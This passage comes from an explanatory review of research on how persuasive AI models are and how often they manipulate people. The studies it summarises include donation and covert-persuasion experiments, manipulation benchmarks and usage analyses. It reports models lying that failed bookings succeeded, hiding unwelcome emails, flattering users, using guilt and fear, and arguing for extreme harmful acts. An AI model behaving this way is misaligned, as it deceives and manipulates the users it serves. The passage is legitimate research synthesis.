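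The chat software may also have held the human persuaders back, because they could not paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply. The researchers had good reason to block pasting, which would have let people use AI-written answers. But a call-centre worker with a file of prepared answers can send far more in 14 minutes than these debaters could, and the AI systems' advantage came from their speed. The AI would also lose much of that advantage in a spoken conversation, because it could talk no faster than a person can listen.

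### Whether the claims had to be true

More claims predicted greater persuasion, whether or not the claims were accurate. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

This result bears on whether gains in persuasion carry over to manipulation. If a false claim works as well as a true one, an AI system that can produce 37 claims in a conversation has the same advantage when it deceives as when it informs. But in the last of the *Science* experiments, additional inaccurate claims added almost nothing to persuasion. The two studies are hard to reconcile, partly because persuaders who make many accurate claims also tend to make more inaccurate ones, and neither study randomly varied accuracy while holding the number of claims constant.

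The quiz and conspiracy experiments assigned models to argue for truth or falsehood, and the models deceived people effectively in both experiments. The evidence suggests that producing more information helps deceivers, but doesn't establish that it helps them as much as it helps honest persuaders.

### Asking for money

People give up nothing when they change their opinion on the state pension age. Earlier research had also found that an AI system's success in changing attitudes did not predict its success in getting people to act, and that conversations full of facts were less effective at getting people to act. The fourth experiment therefore involved asking people for money.

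Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 canvassers, or with an AI about something unrelated. The canvassers came from a company that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told Claude to use concrete facts about what a donation would achieve. The median conversation lasted about ten minutes.

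Compared with the control group, Claude raised donations by 21.3 percent of the bonus, or about 21 pence per person, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 percent. Claude was more than three times as effective, a much wider margin than in any of the contests over political attitudes. The version released in June had a smaller gap between Claude and the canvassers, of 10.8 points. Claude's success came partly from persuading more people to give and partly from larger gifts by those who gave.

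The stakes were low, at 21 pence of unexpected money. People might guard their savings more carefully than a bonus they had just received, and the canvassers again could not use their voices. Even so, the experiment shows that AI systems can get people to part with money, as well as change their survey answers, when the request is small and made during the conversation.

### How long the effects lasted

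In September 2026, the researchers invited everyone back, about 5 to 10 months after the political conversations, depending on the experiment. The AI systems' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, a drop of about 85 percent. The human persuaders' effects had also faded substantially.

Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation, and again chose how much to give to the charity. Talking to Claude had increased donations the first time, but the researchers detected no effect on the second donation.

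The researchers planned this follow-up only after the original experiments, and people who return to a survey months later may differ from those who don't. But small differences between the two groups can't explain so large a decline. The effects in the earlier study of conversation had also faded substantially within a month.

Because the persuasive effect fades, the harm depends on when people act. A misleading argument that a voter hears in spring will probably have lost most of its effect by autumn. But if someone transfers money to a fraudster, signs a contract or stops taking a medicine during the conversation, the decision is not undone when the persuasion wears off. A persuader could also return before the effect fades, and an assistant that someone uses every day has that opportunity. Nobody tested whether further conversations would renew the effect or build on it.

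### What the contests left out

All the persuaders in these experiments were strangers to the people they talked to. In ordinary life, much persuasion comes from friends, doctors and long-standing colleagues, and messages from people one knows can be unusually effective. An AI system that out-argues an unfamiliar debater might still be less persuasive than a friend or relative. It might also be more persuasive than it was in these experiments once people trust it as an adviser.

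The participants were also paid, and most stayed for around a quarter of an hour. Outside an experiment, people can leave the conversation, and many would never start it. The human persuaders were impressive, but the researchers note that experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians might do better than debaters and canvassers.

The researchers assigned every AI system the job of persuading, so the results again show how well the systems persuade but not how likely they are to try unprompted. This is a more important gap for assessing the danger of a small tendency to manipulate. The researchers also did not count manipulative tactics such as guilt trips or invented deadlines.

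They came closest in the donation experiment, where participants rated their partner on seven ways of encouraging people to give. Claude scored higher than the canvassers on all seven, including stirring emotions, making people expect to regret not giving, and building up from small commitments to larger ones, although its instructions had mentioned only facts about the charity's impact. People who have just given money may rate every part of the conversation more highly. An appeal to regret can also be either honest or manipulative, and someone would have to examine what Claude wrote to tell which.

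## How often models manipulate, and whether the tendency stays fixed

To find out how often a chatbot manipulates people, researchers have to read its replies as well as measure whether people changed their minds. Akbulut and colleagues did both with Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's most capable model. It used manipulative tactics in 30.3 percent of its replies when its instructions called for them, and in 8.8 percent when it had a hidden goal but no such instructions. Yet people responded in mostly similar ways in the two cases. Other experiments found that the rate also varies widely with the task and with a model's training, so it is doubtful that successive models share one constant tendency to manipulate.

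### Nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro

The nine experiments had 10,101 participants in total and covered public policy, personal finance and health in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. After giving an initial opinion, each participant either talked with Gemini for at least five exchanges or read a set of one-sided information cards.

In the policy experiments, Gemini argued for or against a proposal such as police use of live facial recognition. Participants could then sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to an invented campaign group. In the finance experiments, participants divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a bonus on their choice. In the health experiments, they chose between two fictitious supplements, such as a fast-acting sleeping tablet that left some users groggy and a slower one with few side effects.

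Gemini always had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to put more money into the risky fund. It was also instructed either to use particular manipulative cues or, with no cues listed, not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.

The eight cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, maligning another group of people, sowing doubt about the people and institutions around the user, and making users doubt their own perception. The language model that judged whether a reply contained a cue was right 95 percent of the time on clear examples that outside experts had labelled. On a harder set, made up largely of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, the judge agreed with ordinary human raters only 57 percent of the time. It agreed with the experts more than those raters did, but still only weakly. The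 researchers had tested the judge only on conversations about policy, so they counted cues only there. The most common were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and maligning others.

If manipulative cues occurred at random across replies, 37 percent of five-reply conversations would contain at least one when Gemini had only a hidden goal, and 84 percent would when it was told to manipulate.

### More manipulation with little extra effect

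The table gives the percentage of participants who responded as the chatbot or cards intended, calculated from the published counts. The figures for changing sides include only participants who started on the other side. The figures for a stronger view include only those who started neutral or in agreement, and count only large shifts.

| Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
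| Policy: changed sides | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Policy: stronger view | 47 | 55 | 56 |
| Policy: signed petition | 34 | 39 | 40 |
| Policy: donated | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Finance: changed preferred fund | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Finance: stronger preference | 17 | 42 | 49 |
| Finance: asked to see an adviser | 17 | 19 | 20 |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52 | 60 | 62 |
| Health: changed preferred supplement | 46 | 41 | 55 |
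| Health: stronger preference | 58 | 50 | 59 |
| Health: asked to see an adviser | 20 | 21 | 21 |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10 | 10 | 11 |

The two versions of Gemini differed significantly on only three of the twelve outcomes: a stronger preference in finance and both measures of preference in health. None was in public policy, the only subject in which the researchers had counted cues.

However, before rounding, the version told to manipulate did at least slightly better on all twelve outcomes. The same people contributed to several outcomes, so the twelve results are not independent, but the pattern suggests that the instructions to manipulate helped a little. For the petition, a rough calculation from the counts puts the true difference between −2.4 and 5.5 percentage points, so a small benefit from manipulation could easily have gone undetected.

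In the health experiments, Gemini did no better than the cards unless it was told to manipulate, and on one measure it did significantly worse. Participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on other subjects. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety training on health may have made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews by people who had tried the supplements.

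Results also varied by country. Participants in India were more likely than those elsewhere to sign a policy petition, although fewer of them moved to a stronger view. Results from one country or subject may therefore be a poor guide to results in another.

### Multiplying propensity by efficacy

The simple model of harm multiplies the rate of manipulation by its probability of success. It would be a mistake to take that probability from an ordinary persuasion experiment, because manipulative cues may not account for all the persuasion. Gemini's rate of cues was 3.4 times as high when it was instructed to manipulate. If the cues accounted for all the persuasion, its advantage over the cards in petition signatures should have grown by about the same factor, from 5 points to 18, but it grew only to 7.

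Most of the persuasion must therefore have come from something else, presumably ordinary arguments. The input to the harm model is how much manipulation adds to what the same chatbot would have achieved honestly. For political opinions, that effect was too small to detect in these experiments. The process harm still more than tripled, because people faced far more attempts to bypass their judgement.

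The extra effect might be larger in fraud, where the manipulator has no honest case to make. A model that uses guilt trips because its instructions list them may also do so clumsily, whereas one that had learned when they work might time them better.

The researchers also found that people were less likely to change their views or act in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their views in conversations where it disparaged others or cast doubt on the user's surroundings.

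These correlations don't show that guilt backfires or that maligning people works. A chatbot may use guilt only after its other arguments have failed, so guilt would appear mostly in conversations where the person was already hard to persuade. Someone who already distrusts the news may be easy to persuade and also prompt the chatbot to make remarks about dishonest journalists. The researchers also tested many pairs of cues and outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, so a few of the correlations may be false positives.

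### The rate without a hidden goal

The 8.8 percent figure is the rate at which Gemini manipulates people when someone has secretly told it to change a person's mind, not the rate at which it does so of its own accord. The figure may be a fair guide to a chatbot that a shop or a campaign has set up to sell something, but not to one that is helping with homework.

The closest estimate of how often a model manipulates without being told to comes from conversations between Gemini and a language model playing the user. The judge found manipulative cues in 1.9 percent of Gemini's replies when its instructions were simply to help the user reach a decision, 22.3 percent when it had a hidden goal, and 64.5 percent when it was instructed to manipulate. The last two rates are more than twice those found with real people, so the rate with real people might be below 1 percent when Gemini is only asked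 to help.

Even the 1.9 percent may be mostly mistakes by the judge, because its scores on the clear examples imply that it wrongly flagged about 5 percent of those with no cue. When so few replies are flagged, a researcher would need people to check each one before concluding that the model had manipulated anyone.

### Whether more capable models manipulate more

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models in 1,000 invented situations, such as a retiree choosing where to put a pension. Each model talked for four turns with GPT-4o, which played a user with particular weaknesses. Another copy of GPT-4o then scored the conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative strategies, for a maximum total of 150.

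Only DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.6-Plus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 averaged more than 30 points. These four models also ranked in the top five for general ability on a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The other model in the top five, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, ranked second for ability but scored significantly lower for manipulation than those four. Yue and colleagues conclude that greater ability may raise the risk of manipulation, but that developers can prevent this through training.

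The test strongly encouraged every model to manipulate. The instructions described the model as a "dialogue-guiding AI", set it a hidden target, listed the user's vulnerabilities and told it to plan how to reach the target. A more capable model follows complicated instructions better, so its higher score could reflect obedience or skill rather than a stronger tendency to manipulate.

The scoring was also harsh. The judge was told that even one extra sympathetic sentence could count and that it should not give zeros lightly. It also read each model's private planning notes. GPT-5.4 wrote the shortest notes of the 13 models, which may have given the judge less to mark. Human raters agreed with the judge only moderately (a correlation of 0.46). The comparison between models is therefore more informative than the scores, which cannot be converted into a rate of manipulation.

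The most common strategies were subtle, such as flattery, excessive empathy and pretending to be neutral. In 13,000 conversations, the judge never found a model flatly denying the user's experience or persisting in an error after the user had pointed it out.

Emotional blackmail and encouraging dependence were most strongly associated with the simulated user giving in. But among the real people who talked to Gemini, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. The simulated user's instructions gave it a 30 to 60 percent chance of wavering whenever the chatbot touched on a weakness, so its behaviour is poor evidence of what works on people.

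The researchers then changed the instructions for two of the models. When DeepSeek-V3.2 was told to prioritise objectivity and the user's autonomy, its scores for encouraging dependence and for emotional blackmail each fell by more than a point. When it was told to steer the user or keep the conversation going, they rose by 0.7 and 0.4 points. GPT-5.4 lowered the simulated user's resistance only a little, and by about the same amount under both sets of instructions. Models therefore also differ in how much their tendency to manipulate depends on the prompt.

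### The same models in six tasks

If manipulativeness were a stable trait, the models that manipulated most in one task should tend to do so in others. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested this in 13,590 scenarios across six tasks, using six models: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Within each task, the scenarios varied in the wording of the instructions (from forbidding manipulation to permitting it), the incentive, and how hard it was to succeed honestly.

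| Task | What the researchers measured | Strongest influence |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over tokens | Overstating one's valuation by more than 10 percent | Incentive (a penalty for lying) |
| Sharing a village fund | Keeping tokens instead of contributing | Wording of the instructions |
| Debating a false claim | Shifting the jurors' beliefs | The jurors' starting opinions |
| Selling a product | Misleading or false answers to a buyer | Quality of the product |
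| Choosing a candidate | Overrating a favoured candidate | Quality of the candidates |
| Sorting someone's email | Hiding messages on an unwelcome topic | Wording of the instructions |

The researchers ranked the models by their scores on each of the first five tasks when the instructions permitted manipulation, then compared the rankings for each pair of tasks. A rank correlation of 1 means the models came in the same order on both tasks, and 0 means the two orders were unrelated. The average was 0.055, and four of the ten pairs had negative correlations. The model that was most manipulative in debate was the least manipulative in sales. With permission to manipulate, Gemini kept nearly all its tokens from the village fund, but gave misleading or false answers to only 19 percent of the buyer's questions.

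With only six models, any one of these correlations could be far from the true value, but ten that average close to zero are fairly good evidence against a strong common trait. Some of the disagreement between tasks may come from the choice of measures. The debate score records how far the jurors (themselves AI models) moved, which is efficacy rather than propensity, and a model can selfishly keep its tokens without misleading anyone. Tasks that all counted lies might show a more stable trait.

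Zaman and colleagues propose that the main influence on manipulation depends on the kind of statement a model has an incentive to distort. Where it can misrepresent its own intentions or actions, as in bargaining, incentives and instructions matter most. Where it has to misrepresent facts, as in sales, the difficulty of succeeding honestly matters most. A seller of a good product has little reason to lie, whatever its instructions. The researchers based this proposal on the first five tasks and used it to predict the result for email sorting before running that task. The prediction held, and the wording of the instructions had about six times as much influence as difficulty. However, this is only one successful prediction, and the pattern in the first five tasks was not statistically significant after the researchers accounted for the small number of tasks.

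Models given identical instructions also behaved very differently in the email task. A hidden instruction said that messages on a certain topic counted against the assistant's performance. Claude almost never hid these messages, even with permission. With permission, Llama's rate of hiding them was 72 percentage points higher than its rate of misplacing other messages. The gap was still 20 points when Llama was instructed never to let a message's topic affect its handling.

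The researchers also conclude that merely telling a model it will be graded on something hardly affects its behaviour. That was true on average, but in the email task it affected Gemini and Grok about as much as the wording of the instructions did. A shop that tells its chatbot it will be judged on sales therefore cannot assume that doing so is harmless.

In the bargaining results, Claude and Llama lied about equally often overall, in 12 and 10 percent of cases. But when the researchers raised the penalty until lying could never benefit the model, Claude and the other four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, almost stopped lying. Llama, which is not a reasoning model, kept lying about as often. A tester who reported only the average would have missed that Claude's lying depended on the penalty and Llama's hardly did.

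### Agreeing to persuade on harmful topics

Some researchers count attempts at persuasion without measuring whether they succeed. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) defines an attempt as any text with the apparent goal of shaping, reinforcing or changing what someone believes or intends to do. Its test covers 600 statements, from harmless opinions to the claim that the user should commit murder. The researchers instruct one model to persuade a simulated user who disagrees, and a second model judges whether each reply is an attempt. The second model agreed with human raters 84 percent of the time.

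The models always complied on harmless subjects. On 100 extremely harmful ones, such as torture and human trafficking, GPT-4o tried to persuade the user 59 times. When asked instead for direct help with the same acts, it refused every time. Developers had evidently trained it to refuse to help with a crime, but not to refuse to persuade someone to commit one.

FAR.AI, the research organisation that led the work, showed its results to the companies. It later reported in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro made far fewer such attempts.

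The improvement did not last at Google. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never complied with requests to persuade on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly all of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro had complied with 35 percent, and its rate had risen and fallen between versions.

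How long a model was set to reason could also change the result. Gemini 3 Pro complied about 90 percent of the time when set to reason briefly and about 25 percent when set to reason at length. GPT-5.1 and Claude stayed near zero at both settings.

This test measures whether a model obeys an open request, so it is most useful for judging how easily criminals or extremists could misuse the model, not how often it manipulates unprompted. An attempt to persuade can also be honest, though an honest case for torture is hard to imagine.

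For Gemini, though, the results show the same trend as Google's own tests. According to Kowal and colleagues, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had a greater propensity to manipulate than earlier models, but saw no evidence that its manipulation was more effective. They add that the odds of a person changing sides were more than twice as high as with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that the experiment was too small to tell whether this was due to chance. Gemini 3 Pro may therefore manipulate both more often and more effectively than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

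### How training can create the tendency

A developer can make a model more likely to manipulate without meaning to. In 2024, Williams and colleagues trained several models on simulated users' approval, including the one that learned to target vulnerable therapy users. Another worked as a booking assistant whose software returned an error that users could not see. Users rated it badly when it told them about the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.

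The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lies stopped, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This was harder to detect than a false confirmation, which a traveller would eventually discover.

The original model had been through safety training and behaved well in almost all the situations, yet the harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds. The same happened with larger models, up to 27 billion parameters. When the researchers let a trained therapy model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as being for the user's own good. That reasoning could easily have reassured someone checking it for signs of bad intent.

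Training a model on honest persuasion can also make it more likely to argue for harmful positions without being told to. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) took the arguments from Anthropic's study of persuasiveness, removed the 280 deceptive ones and trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to imitate the rest. They then gave it the harmful-topics test without the instruction to persuade. The share of replies that argued for the harmful position rose from 23 to 59 percent on conspiracy theories, from 25 to 33 percent on statements about weakening human control over AI, and from 0 to 4 percent on extremely harmful topics.

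None of the training examples concerned conspiracies or crimes. The model had apparently learned to take a side and argue for it, whereas before it had usually described several points of view. But in the *Science* experiments, training models to imitate successful dialogues had barely made them more persuasive. This kind of training may make a model try to persuade people more often without making it much better at persuading them.

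Chang and colleagues tested only one small model, so larger models with more safety training might respond differently. They also counted attempts to persuade rather than manipulation. Adjusting the model's internal activity towards traits such as malice or flattery while it ran did not reliably increase these attempts. Training it on examples of malicious answers raised attempts on the extremely harmful topics from 0 to 82 percent.

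### What a fixed tendency can mean

Because the rate of manipulation depends so much on circumstances, one percentage can't sensibly describe a whole model's tendency to manipulate. The tendency could be called fixed if a new model manipulates as often as the old one in each situation, under the same instructions. The argument about growing persuasive skill depends on the tendency being fixed in this sense, and researchers can test whether it is by running the same scenarios on both models.

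Even if a model's tendency to manipulate in each kind of conversation stays fixed, its overall rate could change. Suppose a model manipulates in 1 percent of its replies when it is helping a user and in 9 percent when it is selling something for a business. If sales conversations grow from 5 percent of its use to 30 percent, its overall rate rises from 1.4 to 3.4 percent. Companies that use chatbots for sales can therefore increase manipulation, just as developers can.

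The few comparisons between successive models give little reason to expect a constant rate, even in the same situation. Compliance with extremely harmful requests fell from more than half the time to almost never in OpenAI's models, and rose from about a third of the time to nearly always in Google's. These changes are much larger than the gain of about a third in persuasiveness between two versions of GPT-4o. Nobody has yet measured whether rates of unprompted manipulation vary as much. If they do, the total harm from a new model could depend more on how its developer trained it to behave than on how much more persuasive it had become.

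Assuming a constant tendency is still useful for working out what greater skill would do by itself. But it is a weak forecast for a particular model, whose actual rate of manipulation could be higher or lower. A developer would have to measure the rate again after each round of training, using the instructions that its business customers actually write.

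## What happens outside the laboratory

In most persuasion experiments, researchers pay people to discuss a chosen subject with a chatbot. In daily life, people use chatbots to fix software, write job applications or plan dinner, so a model inclined to push some view can do so only if the subject comes up or the model raises it. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot's covert arguments had little effect even on the people they reached. There is also little evidence so far that AI persuasion has changed the result of an election. But popular chatbots hold so many conversations that a failure in one of every thousand could affect tens of thousands of people a day.

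### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

Velez and colleagues built a chatbot with web search, voice conversation and file uploads that people could use in place of ChatGPT or Claude. In the summer of 2026, they emailed almost 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. For four weeks, the researchers paid participants to use the chatbot for tasks such as planning trips, so that they would become familiar with it. Participants' trust in the chatbot rose slightly over that time.

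The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. For 1,422 of them, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income when a conversation touched on subjects such as jobs, taxes or poverty. Another 1,106 used the ordinary chatbot. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

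The covert chatbot could mention basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally. A second model deleted closing paragraphs in which the mention seemed forced. This is the closest test so far of a slight, hidden tendency in ordinary use, although the researchers gave the chatbot that tendency themselves. They did not ask it to make false claims, use guilt or invent deadlines, so they measured covert persuasion and not the effect of manipulative tactics.

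The researchers chose basic income because they expected it to be easy to argue about covertly. Politicians seldom discuss it, so few people have firm views, and it is relevant to everyday questions about work and money. They expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the argument, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story to every user's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, basic income had come up in at least one conversation for 60 percent of the covert group, but the chatbot raised it in only about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations.

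The covert arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (95 percent interval from almost exactly zero to 0.069), compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. On the hypothetical ballot, they shifted 1 percent of the vote (interval from −1.6 to 3.7), compared with 21 percent for the open conversation, so their true effect on votes could be zero. A one-point shift would be 500,000 votes among 50 million voters, and Velez and colleagues note that effects of this size could matter in a close election. They expect a smaller effect on subjects people already feel strongly about.

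### How much of the gap exposure explains

Perhaps the covert arguments worked as well as the open conversation but reached too few people. Dividing the average effect by the share of people reached gives a rough check:

0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations per person reached

That is still only about a sixth of 0.36. If the chatbot had reached everyone and affected them all equally, the gap between covert and open persuasion would have shrunk from 0.326 to 0.303, or by about 7 percent. Incomplete exposure therefore explains only a small part of the gap.

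The division assumes that the hidden instruction had no effect on users whose chatbot never mentioned basic income. If the instruction also slanted answers about taxes or poverty without naming the policy, some of the measured effect would come from people counted as unexposed, and 0.057 would be too high. The calculation also assumes that the ordinary chatbot never raised the subject.

Velez and colleagues did a stricter calculation, counting only users whose chatbot had argued its assigned side. Being in the covert group raised the share of such users by 51 percentage points, which gives an effect of 0.068 per person (0.000 to 0.136). Even the top of that range is well under half the effect of the open conversation.

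| Kind of persuasion | Effect in standard deviations | Compared with the open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Covert, averaged over everyone in the group | 0.034 | 9% |
| Covert, per person who had a mention | 0.057 | 16% |
| Covert, per person who heard the assigned side | 0.068 | 19% |
| The same, for people with an opening in the last 24 hours | 0.14 | 39% |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 100% |

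Part of the remaining gap probably comes from length. The sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words in a typical covert conversation and 212 in the open one. Timing probably matters too, because people answered the survey immediately after the open conversation but might have heard the covert argument weeks earlier. The covert effect was considerably larger among the respondents, about a quarter of the total, who had a conversation with an opening to bring up basic income within a day of finishing the survey. But these people chose when to talk about economic subjects, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

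A side experiment during the four introductory weeks tested whether a chatbot with a hidden instruction could persuade people when they discussed the relevant subject. The researchers paid participants to talk to the chatbot about social media. It secretly argued to some of them that social media is good for mental health, and gave the others a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, three times the effect of a passing mention of basic income. The difference fell to 0.10 after three weeks and to 0.03 after nine weeks, and the last figure could be due to chance. A chatbot with a hidden motive can therefore still persuade people if the conversation is about the relevant subject.

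It is less clear whether more covert arguments would have changed more minds. Using each person's earlier conversations, the researchers predicted how often the chatbot would find an opening to argue for its assigned side. The third of users with the most predicted openings heard that side 1.87 times on average, compared with 0.78 times for the third with the fewest, but the first group was no more persuaded. However, the uncertainty in this comparison was about as large as the covert effect, so the comparison would probably not have detected a real increase.

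### What a small average can hide

The default model in the experiment was DeepSeek V3.2, and only 28 percent of participants switched to the stronger one, Claude Sonnet 5. In a separate test of open conversations about basic income, DeepSeek moved people by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude by 0.82. If DeepSeek did all the covert arguing and the same ratio held there, using Claude throughout would have raised the covert effect from 0.034 to about 0.05. The gain would have been very small, even with a model almost 50 percent more persuasive, because the model would still have had so few chances to argue. The researchers relied on instructions alone, and post-training for persuasion might have increased the effect further.

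The small average could also hide serious harm to a few vulnerable users. About 1,150 people in the covert group completed the final survey. If the chatbot had moved 23 of them, or 2 percent, by a full standard deviation each and left everyone else unaffected, the average effect would have been 0.02 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance in this experiment.

A model with its own goal might also pick better moments to manipulate than one that follows a rule about passing mentions. It could give honest answers for months and mislead only users who ask how to vote. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis in which about 0.01 percent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 were requests for a voting recommendation. That is rare, but it amounts to about 1,000 requests in every 10 million conversations, all from people who have asked to be influenced.

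Users in the covert group had some sense that their chatbot was trying to persuade them. On a five-point scale, they rated it 0.13 points higher for this than the ordinary chatbot's users rated theirs. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it as much as the other users did theirs and sent about as many messages, so their mild suspicion hardly protected them during the eight weeks. Participants might also have noticed more readily than people outside the experiment would, because the consent form had warned them that they might see persuasive information.

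### What observers have seen in real chatbots

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball, sinus treatments and other unrelated subjects. Velez and colleagues use this to illustrate the fear that a company could steer millions of users by changing a chatbot's instructions or training. Because Grok raised the subject unprompted, the claims reached people who would never have asked about South Africa, but they were also easy to notice. Nobody compared Grok's users with a control group, so the episode shows how easily such a message can spread, but not whether anyone believed it.

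In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for less obvious problems in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They used language models to rate the conversations, so no researcher had to read them. The ratings measured "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values.

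Anthropic reports that Sharma and McCain found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in about one in 1,300 conversations. In some of these, Claude confirmed someone's belief that government agents were persecuting them. The rate was one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions, such as sending a partner a message that Claude had written. Milder forms of each occurred in between one in 70 and one in 50 conversations.

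If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, a figure Sharma and colleagues consider conservative, about 76,000 of them would carry a severe risk of distorted beliefs. The researchers also found signs of actual harm. People appeared to have adopted a false belief in 0.048 percent of conversations, which would be roughly 48,000 a day, and to have acted against their own values in 0.018 percent, or roughly 18,000 a day. Some wrote that they immediately regretted a message or that "it wasn't me". The true numbers may be higher, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice don't always come back to say so.

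Rates this low are sensitive to rating errors. The rating model came within one level of a human rater more than 95 percent of the time, but the scale had only four levels, from none to severe. A moderate risk of distorted beliefs was about five times as common as a severe one. If the model had rated one in ten of the moderate conversations as severe, those errors would make up about half of the severe total.

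These figures are also not rates of manipulation. Claude most often distorted people's beliefs by agreeing too readily with what they already thought, and less often by inventing facts. Anthropic stresses that users usually asked for these answers and accepted them with little resistance. The figures therefore can't serve as the propensity in the model of expected harm, but they support its first step, that a very rare failure can still affect many people.

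The failures were most common in the conversations where they could do the most damage. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1 percent of those on software. The risk rose with the user's vulnerability, and about one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. Because many conversations are about programming, the average risk across all conversations understates the risk to someone in a personal crisis.

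Users also rated the risky conversations more favorably than usual. Approval fell below average once people seemed to have acted against their values, but it stayed high when they had adopted false beliefs. Training a model on immediate approval could therefore reinforce the problem, as happened with the simulated therapy users. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe risks rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was the models, a change in who gave ratings, or people's growing willingness to discuss personal matters.

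### What it costs to persuade a voter

Anyone who wants to persuade voters with a chatbot must first get them to talk to it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of doing this and compared it with that of ordinary advertising. In their first experiment, conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay lower college fees by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of that increase remained a month later. A three-minute video of a teacher was equally effective.

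The researchers then ran advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat, some of which offered $1 for a conversation. They also worked out the cost of recruiting through Prolific, a website where people take paid surveys. The cost per persuaded voter is the cost of a conversation divided by the lasting effect. For the advertisements that offered no payment, that is $3.68 / 0.05, or about $74.

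| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement, lowest expert estimate | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| YouTube advertisement, median expert estimate | $0.05 | 0.7 points | $7 |

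Chen and colleagues published every figure in the last column except the $7, which follows from their data. They asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect in an experiment would persist in real life. The answers ranged from 1 to 60 percent, with a median of 14 percent, and the researchers used the lowest, 1 percent. For the chatbots, they assumed the entire effect would persist, although people recruited through Meta seemed less engaged and harder to persuade than those on Prolific.

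Using the median estimate for advertisements, the chatbots cost about seven to ten times as much per voter. Applying the same 14 percent to the chatbots would raise their cost to between $340 and $530. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites the original comparison as a sign that persuasion has become very cheap, at least in theory. The calculation doesn't support that conclusion unless advertisements lose far more of their effect outside the laboratory than chatbots do.

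Finding enough people was also difficult. Of 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, only 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues calculated that, at that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would win about 57,000 votes. Prolific had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough to win 5,500 votes.

If the chatbot became twice as persuasive and recruitment costs stayed the same, each persuaded voter would cost half as much. But the number of people willing to talk to it, which limits a large campaign, would not necessarily grow.

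### Whether AI persuasion should be visible by now

AI systems that out-persuade champion debaters are available to every campaign and intelligence agency, so Tadepalli argues that we should see the results. In the 2026 American midterm elections, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90 percent of that spending and lost heavily. Tadepalli reasons that Republicans should have beaten their polls if the advertisements had changed many minds. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

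This is weak evidence about conversational persuasion, because an advertisement made with AI can't answer a voter's objections. A four-point polling error would also hide a one-point effect, like the one estimated in the basic-income experiment, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements.

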